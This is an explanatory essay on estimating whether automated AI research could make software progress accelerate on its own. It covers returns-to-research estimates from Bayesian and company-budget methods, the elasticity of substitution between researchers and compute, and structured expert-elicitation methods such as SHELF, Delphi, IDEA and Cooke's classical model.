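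Bayesian estimation still gives an answer because it starts from a prior. Erdil and colleagues gave λ and β separate half-Cauchy priors. This distribution covers all positive numbers, and the version they chose has a median of 1, a long upper tail, and a 90% interval from 0.078 to 12.7. The implied prior for r also has a median of 1, but its 90% interval is wider, from 0.027 to 37.5.

The four fields were computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) and linear programming (finding the best solution under linear constraints). To measure effort, Erdil and colleagues counted the people who had written papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of research publications.

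| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Simple ratio | Median of r | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

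All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and that estimate uses an especially weak measure of progress. Erdil and colleagues relied on a claim in one paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and they assigned algorithms the two-year doubling time usually quoted for hardware.

One observed growth rate narrows the interval for r from three orders of magnitude to less than one, and much of that narrowing comes from the prior. λ and β aren't enough to predict a growth rate, so Erdil and colleagues also needed a prior for the overall pace. They set it so that steady exponential growth in both effort and efficiency is the typical outcome. Under that prior, an observed growth rate suggests an r near the simple ratio. In computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median r is within 5% of that ratio.

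The Bayesian method still treats steady growth as likely, though not certain, and it gives a range instead of a single value. One growth rate isn't enough to check whether progress was steady. Researchers could check this only for Stockfish, where the ratio was wrong by a factor of three. Erdil and colleagues warn that the method's intervals understate the uncertainty because they hold only if the model is right.

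The individual exponents remain almost unknown. In computer vision, for example, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. The median of λ is above 1 in all four fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Few people believe that, so there is another reason to distrust calculations that use the difference between λ and β from such estimates.

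### Two answers for language models

Ho and Whitfill added language modelling, the field takeoff modellers care about most, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025). They used the same Bayesian method, again with wide priors under which exponential growth is the typical outcome, but measured effort by the number of papers. For language models, they counted papers that OpenAlex lists under both natural language processing and deep learning.

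The 90% credible intervals for r are 0.727 to 2.094 in computer vision, 0.380 to 2.708 in reinforcement learning and 1.069 to 3.212 in language models. Central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest in language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

That result depends on one average rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The Bayesian estimate stays near the simple ratio, so r is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain. The low end of the 2024 estimate's range is a gain of 1.8 times a year. Using that rate instead of about 3 would lower the central value of r for language models from 1.9 to about 1.

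Papers are also a strange measure of effort in a field where companies do much of the work and train most of the important models. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a separate calculation from the resources of one company, OpenAI, between 2022 and 2025. Research effort there combines computation and labour, and its growth rate is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two. Assuming steady progress,

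r = g / (ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L)

Here g_K is the growth rate of computation, g_L is the growth rate of staff, and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of research effort with respect to computation.

All growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means multiplying by e^1.1, or about 3, each year. OpenAI's spending on computation grew at a rate of 1.3 (3.7 times a year) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3 times a year). To set ε, Ho and Whitfill used the share of research money that goes to computation, because a company that spends efficiently in a competitive market should divide its budget in proportion to what each input contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, gives about 75%. The average is 67%. So

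r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The choice of ε hardly affects this. At 59% r is 0.99, and at 75% it is 0.93.

The paper count gives about 1.9 for the same field, so 0.96 is half that and falls below the 90% interval. Nearly all of the difference comes from the growth of effort. With efficiency growing at a rate of 1.1, an r of 1.9 implies that effort doubled about every 14 months, while OpenAI's combined inputs doubled about every seven months. Nobody has shown which figure is closer to the growth of the effort that actually improved language models.

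The result of the OpenAI calculation also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. With the other inputs unchanged, r equals 1 if algorithms improve by a factor of 3.2 a year, but published estimates of that rate fall well to either side. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1 times a year would make r 0.64, and the 6 times a year that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 would make it 1.56.

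### Which way the errors point

Ideas from outside the measured group usually make estimates of r too low. The Transformer, for instance, uses residual connections, which have roots in computer vision, and OpenAI draws on academic research that its own budget doesn't cover. Leaving out this effort biases r only if it grew at a different rate from the measured effort. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and computation have grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. In an invented example where half the useful effort came from universities and grew at a rate of 0.5, total effort would grow at about 0.83 instead of 1.15, and r would be 1.3 instead of 0.96.

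The size of this correction depends on how useful outside ideas are. Academics often can't test their ideas at the scale of the largest models, so they may contribute less than you'd expect from how many of them there are. There may also be no good way to decide which research to count. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light but gave up, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they didn't know how to add up the research behind them.

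Measuring labour badly can make the estimate of r too high or too low. A count of papers misses people at companies who train models but publish little. If their numbers grew faster than the literature, as OpenAI's staff appears to have done, the count understates the growth of effort and makes r too high. A count of employees overstates the growth of effort and makes r too low if each new recruit adds less than the existing staff. This matters little in the OpenAI calculation, because labour has only a third of the weight. Lowering labour's growth rate from 0.85 to 0.6 would raise r from 0.96 to 1.03.

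Spending is also an imperfect measure of research input. When a field bids up researchers' wages, its budget grows faster than the amount of work it buys, which makes the estimate of r too low. Computing gets cheaper over time, so using spending to measure it makes the estimate too high. If a dollar bought 30% more computation each year, OpenAI's computation would have grown at a rate of about 1.56 rather than 1.3, and r would fall to 0.83.

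Any estimate that counts only people makes r too high, because researchers have also had more computing power for experiments every year. An analyst who leaves it out credits the progress it produced to papers or authors. In the OpenAI calculation, dividing by the growth of staff alone would raise r from 0.96 to 1.3.

Computation can also inflate the measure of progress. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of the measured growth came from using existing designs at larger scale. If a third of it did, r would be a third lower for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

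Leaving out post-training gains makes the estimate of r too low. The 1.1 in the OpenAI calculation is close to the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, which covers only pre-training. OpenAI's staff and computing budget went toward both pre-training and post-training, so the calculation counts all the research inputs but only part of the resulting progress. Ho and Whitfill add that reasoning models may have sped up algorithmic progress. If so, an average over earlier years is too low for the period when OpenAI's inputs were growing fastest.

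These errors don't cancel predictably. Several are each large enough to move an estimate across 1, and nobody has measured most of them.

### Does r exceed 1?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that it probably does. The historical data give their view some support. Most central estimates for software are above 1, including all three that Ho and Whitfill later got from paper counts in AI. The estimates omit post-training, so the true values could be even higher.

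Davidson has also considered corrections that lower the estimates. One is for rising computation, which he thinks should be modest. The most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers can't do many more such experiments than before. He also says the correction doesn't apply to post-training improvements. His median for r after this correction was still about 3. That is well above the central estimates for the three AI fields, so it must already include upward adjustments for progress that the historical series leave out.

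He next corrects for hardware that stops growing. In the past, each increase in scale gave researchers new easy improvements to find, because nobody had worked at that scale before. A company improving its software on a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get those. This correction lowers r again, but there is no data on how much. Figures adjusted in this way helped shape the probability distribution for r that takeoff modellers now use.

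The argument makes r > 1 plausible, but its conclusion depends on judgements about the size of each correction. Someone who accepts every step but thinks rising computation matters twice as much as Davidson thinks it does could estimate r to be below 1.

Epoch AI interprets the 2024 results more cautiously. It considers returns above 1 very plausible in software, but doesn't regard the data as strong evidence that software could keep accelerating by itself. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. If so, software progress would be harder without new chips. Ho and Whitfill likewise conclude that the existing data can't settle the question. When they separately correct their estimates for fixed computation, all of them fall below 1, although the size of the correction depends on how well research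 labour can replace computation.

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the historical record and should turn to experiments. They suggest giving different researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve an algorithm. In the historical data, effort and efficiency rise together, and the researchers with the most promising ideas tend to get the most resources. Random budgets would avoid both problems. They also suggest testing how much progress comes from better data, and whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones.

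Companies could help by publishing what they already know, which would be faster than running experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, a better estimate of r requires figures on how research spending divides between people, computation for experiments and computation for running AI systems that do research. Few organisations could test whether an improvement holds at the scale of the largest models, because that requires enough computation to train one.

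## Estimating whether research labour can replace computation

Full automation of AI research would give a company far more researchers but hardly any more chips. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, raising research labour 900-fold. The interviews suggested that computation for experiments would probably become a bottleneck, because finding better algorithms often means running tests that need a lot of it.

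How much the extra labour would help depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation. The first attempt to measure σ at AI companies produced two estimates. Multiplying labour by 900 would multiply research effort by about 300 under one estimate and would not increase it under the other.

### The ceiling on research speed

Modellers usually combine the two inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

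E = [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E is research effort, K is computation for experiments and L is research labour. It is convenient to measure K and L relative to today, so that both start at 1. The weight a is then the elasticity of research effort with respect to computation at today's levels. If a is 0.5, 1% more computation adds about 0.5% to research effort. The exponent ρ (rho) is another way of writing σ:

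ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the inputs are substitutes. A company can then keep raising its research effort by adding researchers, without buying more chips, and eventually effort grows in proportion to labour.

If σ is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, E = K^a · L^(1−a). Adding labour can still increase effort without limit, but each doubling of labour less than doubles effort. With a = 0.5, it multiplies effort by 1.41.

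If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so with K fixed at 1, research effort cannot exceed a^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, when ρ = −0.2, and 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, when ρ = −0.4. These values of ρ correspond to σ = 0.83 and σ = 0.71, a difference smaller than the error in most estimates of σ.

| ρ | σ | Effort with 900 times the labour (equal weights) | Ceiling (equal weights) | Ceiling (computation has two-thirds of the weight) |
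|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | none | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 | 58 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Davidson (2025) derives the often-quoted ceiling of 32 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* by giving research labour and computation equal weights, and he calls the weight less important than ρ. But the weight still matters a good deal, since OpenAI's research budget suggests that computation's weight is nearer two thirds, which lowers the ceiling to 7.6.

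Davidson also treats the ceiling as a limit on the speed of progress, which is right only if λ = 1. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort speeds up progress by a factor of 32^0.6, or 8.

σ also changes the condition for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out all three cases, assuming that the number of AI researchers grows with algorithmic efficiency while computation stays fixed. If the inputs are substitutes, the condition is still r > 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case it becomes (1−a)·r > 1, because only labour's share of research effort grows. If the inputs are complements, effort stops growing near the ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as efficiency rises. But then a fixed human workforce would also produce accelerating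 progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Inferring σ from prices

Nobody outside the companies can watch a laboratory swap researchers for chips, so Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to prices. If a company minimises its costs, the CES function implies

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of computation. When computation gets cheaper relative to staff, the company buys more of it per employee, and σ is the strength of that response. If the relative price of computation halves, computation per employee quadruples with σ = 2 but rises by only 41% with σ = 0.5. So the share of the budget that goes to computation rises as computation gets cheaper if σ is above 1, and falls if σ is below 1.

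Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They took staff numbers from a commercial database, pay from financial statements and job postings, and computing prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. Their regression gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data), which implies that labour and computation are strong substitutes.

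This version assumes that a given amount of computation is as useful to a researcher in 2024 as it was in 2014. But researchers who want to improve a very large model may need to run experiments on models of nearly that size. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

number of experiments = x · (research computation / training computation)

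Here x is the gain from learning about large models through smaller ones. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest run, x is 1,000. This change adds training computation to the regression as a control variable, and σ falls to −0.10. The standard error is 0.18, or 0.42 when data uncertainty is included. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

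The two versions give opposite answers because the non-labour input gets cheaper in one and more expensive in the other. Suppose that over some years the price of computation falls by a factor of 10, wages stay level, and the largest training run becomes 100 times bigger. A unit of computation now costs a tenth as much, but an experiment at the scale of the largest run costs 10 times more. Suppose also that the company's computing bill has grown faster than its wage bill. If the input is computation, the company spent a larger share of its budget on something that got cheaper, as it would if computation and labour were substitutes. If the input is large experiments, it spent a larger share on something that got more expensive, which suggests it couldn't do without them.

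Each version has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw computation were the right input, as the first version assumes, adding training computation to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it changed the estimate enormously. The second version depends on their worst data. They had no figures for each company's research computation, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of large experiments constant throughout the data, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

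Even the 2024 ratio is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Different definitions of training may explain part of the conflict. An error of the same factor every year would do no harm, because the constant in the regression would absorb it, but nobody knows whether the error was constant.

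The estimates held up in most of the checks Whitfill and Wu ran. Leaving out 2024, when AI may already have been helping researchers, gives 2.64 and −0.13. Using only data from DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives 2.30 and −0.01. Something unobserved, such as more productive researchers, might raise both wages and the use of computation, so they also used local wage levels to isolate changes in pay that had other causes. This gives 2.77 and 0.13.

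One check undermines the first version, though Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar. Better algorithms let researchers get more out of each chip, so the effective price of computation has fallen faster than rental prices. Adjusting for this lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1, which is statistically hard to distinguish from the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. The adjusted price also seems the better measure, because the rest of a takeoff model assumes rapid growth in algorithmic efficiency.

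Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair. The standard errors understate the uncertainty, because each is calculated as if its own version of the equation were right. The data give some reason to doubt the high value of 2.58, but they don't rule out either Cobb-Douglas or near-perfect complements.

### Correcting r for fixed computation

Ho and Whitfill use the Cobb-Douglas case as a middle path when they correct their estimates of r. Their ε is the weight a above. After full automation, L grows in proportion to A while K stays fixed, so E grows only as fast as A^(1−ε). Putting this into the law of motion gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ(1−ε) − β). Progress accelerates if the exponent is positive, which means

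(1−ε) · r > 1

With ε near two thirds, this cuts r to a third of its original value. The central estimates for the three AI fields, which ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, now range from 0.4 to about 0.6. The estimate from OpenAI's own resources falls from 0.96 to 0.32. For language models, the upper end of the 90% interval falls from 3.2 to 1.07, so only the very top of the interval stays above 1.

The size of the correction depends on computation's share of the budget, which Ho and Whitfill put between 59% and 75%. Any share in that range brings the central estimate of r for language models, 1.9, below 1. The share would have to be below 47% for r to stay above 1.

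The share may also have changed since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computation was growing by a factor of 3 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of 4. Those figures cover all computation, not just research. But if OpenAI's spending on research computation also grew threefold a year while its staff grew 2.3-fold and average pay stayed the same, a share of 59% in 2024 would have become about 71% by 2026. A steadily rising share would be a problem for the correction, because in the Cobb-Douglas case a cost-minimising company spends a constant share on each input even when prices change.

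Estimates based on budget shares assume that companies minimise their costs. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a company doesn't, its spending shares reflect only what it believes about the value of more chips or more staff. Those beliefs could be fairly inaccurate in a young industry where both have been hard to get.

Davidson starts from the same Cobb-Douglas assumption and concludes that returns are comfortably high enough for software progress to accelerate. So the dispute with Ho and Whitfill is about r as well as σ. For software progress to accelerate, the uncorrected r must exceed 2 if computation has half the weight, and 3 if it has two thirds. Davidson's estimates of r are high enough to make this possible, but most estimates from paper counts are not.

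### Borrowing values from other industries

Before anyone had tried to measure σ at AI companies, Epoch AI used a 2014 estimate by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, which put σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at about 0.7 (a ρ of about −0.4). Epoch AI argued that complementarity this strong would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, that range implies ceilings between about 2 and 100.

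Modellers still borrow such values. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets σ at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The central value comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, and comparable models rely on estimates of how labour and capital replace each other in the wider economy. But Tadepalli's σ describes how easily one research task can replace another, and his model leaves out computation for experiments. His value was therefore not meant to describe substitution between labour and experiments, where it would imply a ceiling of about 3.

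Davidson gives several reasons for expecting ρ to be closer to zero in AI research than in factories. The studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, but takeoff models extrapolate the results over several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers might also become smarter and faster.

Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that companies eventually redesign production to suit the inputs they have, so ρ is 0 in the long run even if it is negative in the short run. Davidson thinks AI workers might do this in days or weeks. That is possible, but finding a new way to do research may itself take experiments, in which case the shortage of computation would slow the redesign too.

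Davidson's most important objection is that researchers need experiments, and experiments take less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability stay useful. If researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the latest models, better algorithms don't increase the number of tests, because they raise the effective size of the experiments and of the largest model by the same factor. Davidson replies that small experiments may be enough, and that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computation. The number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has therefore fallen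 over ten years, but progress hasn't slowed as it should have if those experiments were the bottleneck.

A commenter on Davidson's post answered that the number of experiments a single company can run may not have fallen. A company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still spend half its training budget on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the full run. Davidson thinks the companies' training runs have outgrown their computing supplies, but he isn't confident. Data on experiment sizes would settle this, but only the companies have it.

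Another commenter pointed out that the CES function is symmetric, so with a negative ρ, output also has a ceiling when labour is fixed and computation is unlimited. Computation for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and research labour by perhaps three or four, so if ρ were negative, labour should have become a severe bottleneck and companies should have been spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. A third commenter pointed out in reply that the relative price of computation has also fallen by orders of magnitude, so the growth in quantities can't be judged without the prices. Whitfill and Wu later compared quantities with prices.

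Davidson found the symmetry argument fairly compelling against a formula that uses raw computation. The argument is weaker against a formula that uses the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has changed much less. He estimates that effective research labour, adjusted for duplicated work and falling average quality, has grown about tenfold in a decade. Even with ρ = −0.4, hiring more people would still have some value after a tenfold rise in labour, which roughly fits what companies do. The historical record is therefore little evidence against a bottleneck from near-frontier experiments.

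He also thinks the ceilings are implausibly low. If trillions of extremely capable researchers arrived tomorrow, they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software, and he finds it implausible that this would speed up progress less than tenfold. With equal weights, a speed-up of at least tenfold rules out any ρ below about −0.3. This argument chooses the parameter to fit a judgement about the result, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling instead. He settles on a range of −0.2 to 0.

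Davidson thinks values of ρ in this range make little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but the CES formula implies a substantial difference earlier. With equal weights, a 900-fold rise in labour multiplies research effort by 30 if ρ is 0 and by 10 if ρ is −0.2, so a modeller who picks the wrong end of the range misestimates research effort by a factor of three at the moment of full automation.

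### Experiments and surveys

Records of past research can show how much computation researchers used, but not how much they needed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the computation behind published innovations. It leaves out failed projects and the earlier work that each innovation built on, and it doesn't model how researchers would adapt to having less computation. If chips became scarce, researchers would have a reason to run smaller tests and choose them more carefully.

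Randomising computing budgets, as Ho and Whitfill propose, would avoid this problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomise labour as well, so that some teams get more people, some get more computation and some get both. Researchers could then estimate σ by comparing the teams, without assuming that companies spend wisely. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. The obvious obstacle is that a company would have to give scarce chips to teams that might not make the best use of them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of extra people, which would be cheaper.

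Their cheapest proposal is to survey managers, who would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with twice both. Under the CES formula, these three answers are enough to work out λ, a and ρ. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so it multiplies progress by 2^λ. The inputs are Cobb-Douglas if the gain from doubling both equals the product of the two separate gains, and complements if it is larger.

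A doubling is too small a change to reveal much about ρ. With equal weights and λ = 1, twice the researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 1.41 if ρ is 0 and by 1.38 if ρ is −0.4. No manager could tell these apart, yet adding researchers could speed up progress without limit if ρ is 0, and by a factor of at most 5.7 if ρ is −0.4. The survey would still be useful for estimating a and λ, or for detecting an extreme case such as σ near zero, where twice the researchers would barely speed up progress.

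A thirtyfold increase in labour would be far more informative, because the speed-up would be 5.5 in one case and 3.2 in the other. Few companies could expand a team's staff that much, but companies could give a team 30 times as many AI agents. The experimenters would then need to estimate how many researchers the agents were equivalent to, or they might attribute a small speed-up to a shortage of chips when the cause was weak agents.

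Such a trial would also have to vary the size of the model the team is trying to improve. Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody knows whether larger training runs require more computation for experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on this point. If teams with the same budget find equally good improvements for small and large models, raw computation is the right input. If their results get worse as the target model grows, the number of near-frontier experiments is the better measure.

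## How to get usable probability judgements from experts

Until companies run trials like these, modellers have to ask people what they think would happen. Casual answers tend to be poor, so statisticians and psychologists have developed elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability judgements from experts. Even a good procedure can't supply knowledge that nobody has. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

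### From a belief to a distribution

A facilitator, who knows the procedure but needn't know the subject, first defines the quantity so that someone could in principle measure it. Takeoff modellers need to estimate how much full automation would speed up AI research, but "How much faster would AI research go?" is too vague. One expert might compare the new pace with today's, and another with the pace just before full automation, when AI would already be doing much of the work, so they could give very different numbers even if they agreed about what would happen.

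A speed-up is a ratio, and *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) advises against phrasing questions in terms of ratios that experts don't normally use. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking about things an expert might observe directly. So the facilitator could describe a leading AI company that has just replaced all its researchers with AI systems and will get no new chips, then ask how many months the company will need to match its current benchmark score with a tenth of the training computation.

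The modeller then converts the expert's answer into a speed-up. If algorithms improve threefold a year today, a tenfold gain takes about 25 months, so an answer of 5 months means a speed-up of 5. If they improve tenfold a year, the gain takes 12 months, and the same answer means a speed-up of only 2.4. Published estimates include both rates. If the expert gave the speed-up directly, her answer would mix her view of automation with her view of current progress, and nobody could separate them later.

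Next, the facilitator and the expert go through the evidence. O'Hagan (2019) explains in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that people rely too much on evidence they can easily recall, which is often recent or from their own experience. A researcher who spent last month waiting for chips may overestimate the shortage of computing power.

The facilitator asks for numbers only after that, starting with the extremes. Suppose the expert finds anything under 1 month or over 36 months hard to believe. The facilitator then asks for her median, and she says 6 months. She splits the probability on each side of the median in half, which gives quartiles of 3 and 12 months. If she had given the median first, she would probably have set her limits too close to it.

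The facilitator now fits a distribution. Both quartiles are a factor of two from the median, so a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) passes through all three numbers. Finally, the facilitator shows the expert what the curve implies. About 4% of the probability lies below 1 month and 4% above 36 months, which fits her limits fairly well. If human researchers would need 25 months, the curve implies a 20% chance of a more than tenfold speed-up and an 8% chance that the AI researchers would be slower than the humans.

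She may not have realised that her answers implied this. She can defend the 8%, perhaps by arguing that the easy improvements might have run out by then, or revise her quartiles. Many other curves fit the same three numbers but differ in the tails, so the tails need the most careful checking. The facilitator also records her reasons, which *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires in every method.

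### Measured errors

Experts' intervals are usually too narrow. O'Hagan reports that in studies where people gave 95% intervals, sometimes only about 65% of the intervals contained the true value. If an expert this overconfident gave a 95% interval of 2 to 32 for the speed-up, the corrected interval would run from 0.4 to nearly 150, which is about 2.1 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, assuming a log-normal distribution.

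Part of this result may come from the choice of questions. O'Hagan notes that researchers often use facts from reference books and may unconsciously pick surprising ones. But experts also do badly on questions from their own fields. Hanea and Nane collected results for 322 experts in professional studies from before 2006, and 73% of them failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate. These tests also detect other faults, such as medians that are consistently too high, so the failures aren't all due to overconfidence.

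One cause may be that people can't tell small probabilities apart. O'Hagan asked people on a training course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport, a trip that should take 33 minutes in usual traffic. A randomly chosen group first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and the rest first gave a time they were "almost sure" to beat. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people have one idea of a safe upper limit and give it regardless of the probability specified in the question. Quartiles avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to judge a 5% chance.

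O'Hagan tested anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears, on ten courses, with about 90 people answering each version of the question. He told them that 18.8 million people in England and Wales had given a census answer other than "Christian", and asked how probable it was that more than 8 million of them were Muslim, and that more than 2 million were. People who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. This held in every course, except for one question in one course. An interviewer who first asks whether automation would speed up research 30-fold will therefore probably get higher answers than one who starts with threefold. If the interviewer asks for extremes first, they still act as anchors, but the expert chooses them herself and they pull in opposite directions.

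The way a questionnaire divides up the possible answers also affects the probabilities people give. In another of O'Hagan's randomised exercises, people assigned probabilities to the number of medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. One version had a single category for fewer than 60 medals, and people gave it an average probability of 0.077. The other version split that category in two, and the two parts together received 0.104. O'Hagan regards this small sample as supportive but not conclusive, though the result agrees with a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein on reasons why a car might not start. When they merged several reasons into "all other problems", people gave higher probabilities to the reasons still listed.

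People seem to spread probability fairly evenly over the categories they are shown. Respondents would therefore probably give more total probability to speed-ups over 10 if a survey had separate boxes for "10 to 30" and "over 30" than if it had one box for "over 10".

### Discussion, rounds and anonymity

A modeller usually wants one distribution from several experts. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley's Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) produces it through discussion. The experts first make their judgements separately. A facilitator then shows them one another's answers, and they discuss why the answers differ. One expert may, for example, know of failed experiments that the others haven't heard about.

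The experts don't have to end up with the same belief. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) explain that experts who still disagree consider how a rational impartial observer would describe the group's views. In O'Hagan (2023), *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, individuals give quartiles or similar values, while the group gives probabilities, such as the chance that the tenfold gain takes less than 3 months. Changing the form of the question makes it harder for people simply to defend their earlier numbers.

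Discussion can cause its own problems, because junior people may defer to senior ones, a forceful speaker can dominate, and the effort to agree can make a group overconfident. Groups don't always become overconfident, though. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, found that group work left experts less certain.

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately and without discussion, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. The answers should converge after several rounds, but there is no standard for how much agreement is enough. Soares and colleagues found thresholds from 51% to 80% for single values. Some of the convergence may be conformity, because an expert can see from the summary that she is an outlier, but not why. The European Food Safety Authority's version doesn't require consensus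 and combines the experts' distributions mathematically after a fixed number of rounds.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds discussion to the Delphi rounds. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes how each participant gives a lower, upper and best estimate, discusses the group's results, and then answers again. The facilitator combines the second answers with a formula. Participants only have to agree on the meaning of the terms, and their estimates stay anonymous.

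*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites evidence that sharing information makes Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA groups have also made accurate predictions about which research findings would replicate. Whether a finding replicates is a yes-or-no question that a repeat experiment can settle, so these results are only weak evidence about how well IDEA would work for a quantity like the speed-up. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost none of the choices a facilitator has to make have much empirical support.

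### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts instead of seeking agreement among them. Experts answer the questions the modeller cares about along with "seed" questions, whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. Experts who do better on the seed questions get more weight in the final distribution. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating experts as statistical hypotheses.

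An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the intervals in roughly those proportions. With M seed questions, the test statistic is

2M · Σ s·ln(s/p)

where p is the probability she gave an interval, s is the share of true answers that fell in it, and the sum runs over the four intervals. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance, which analysts read from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

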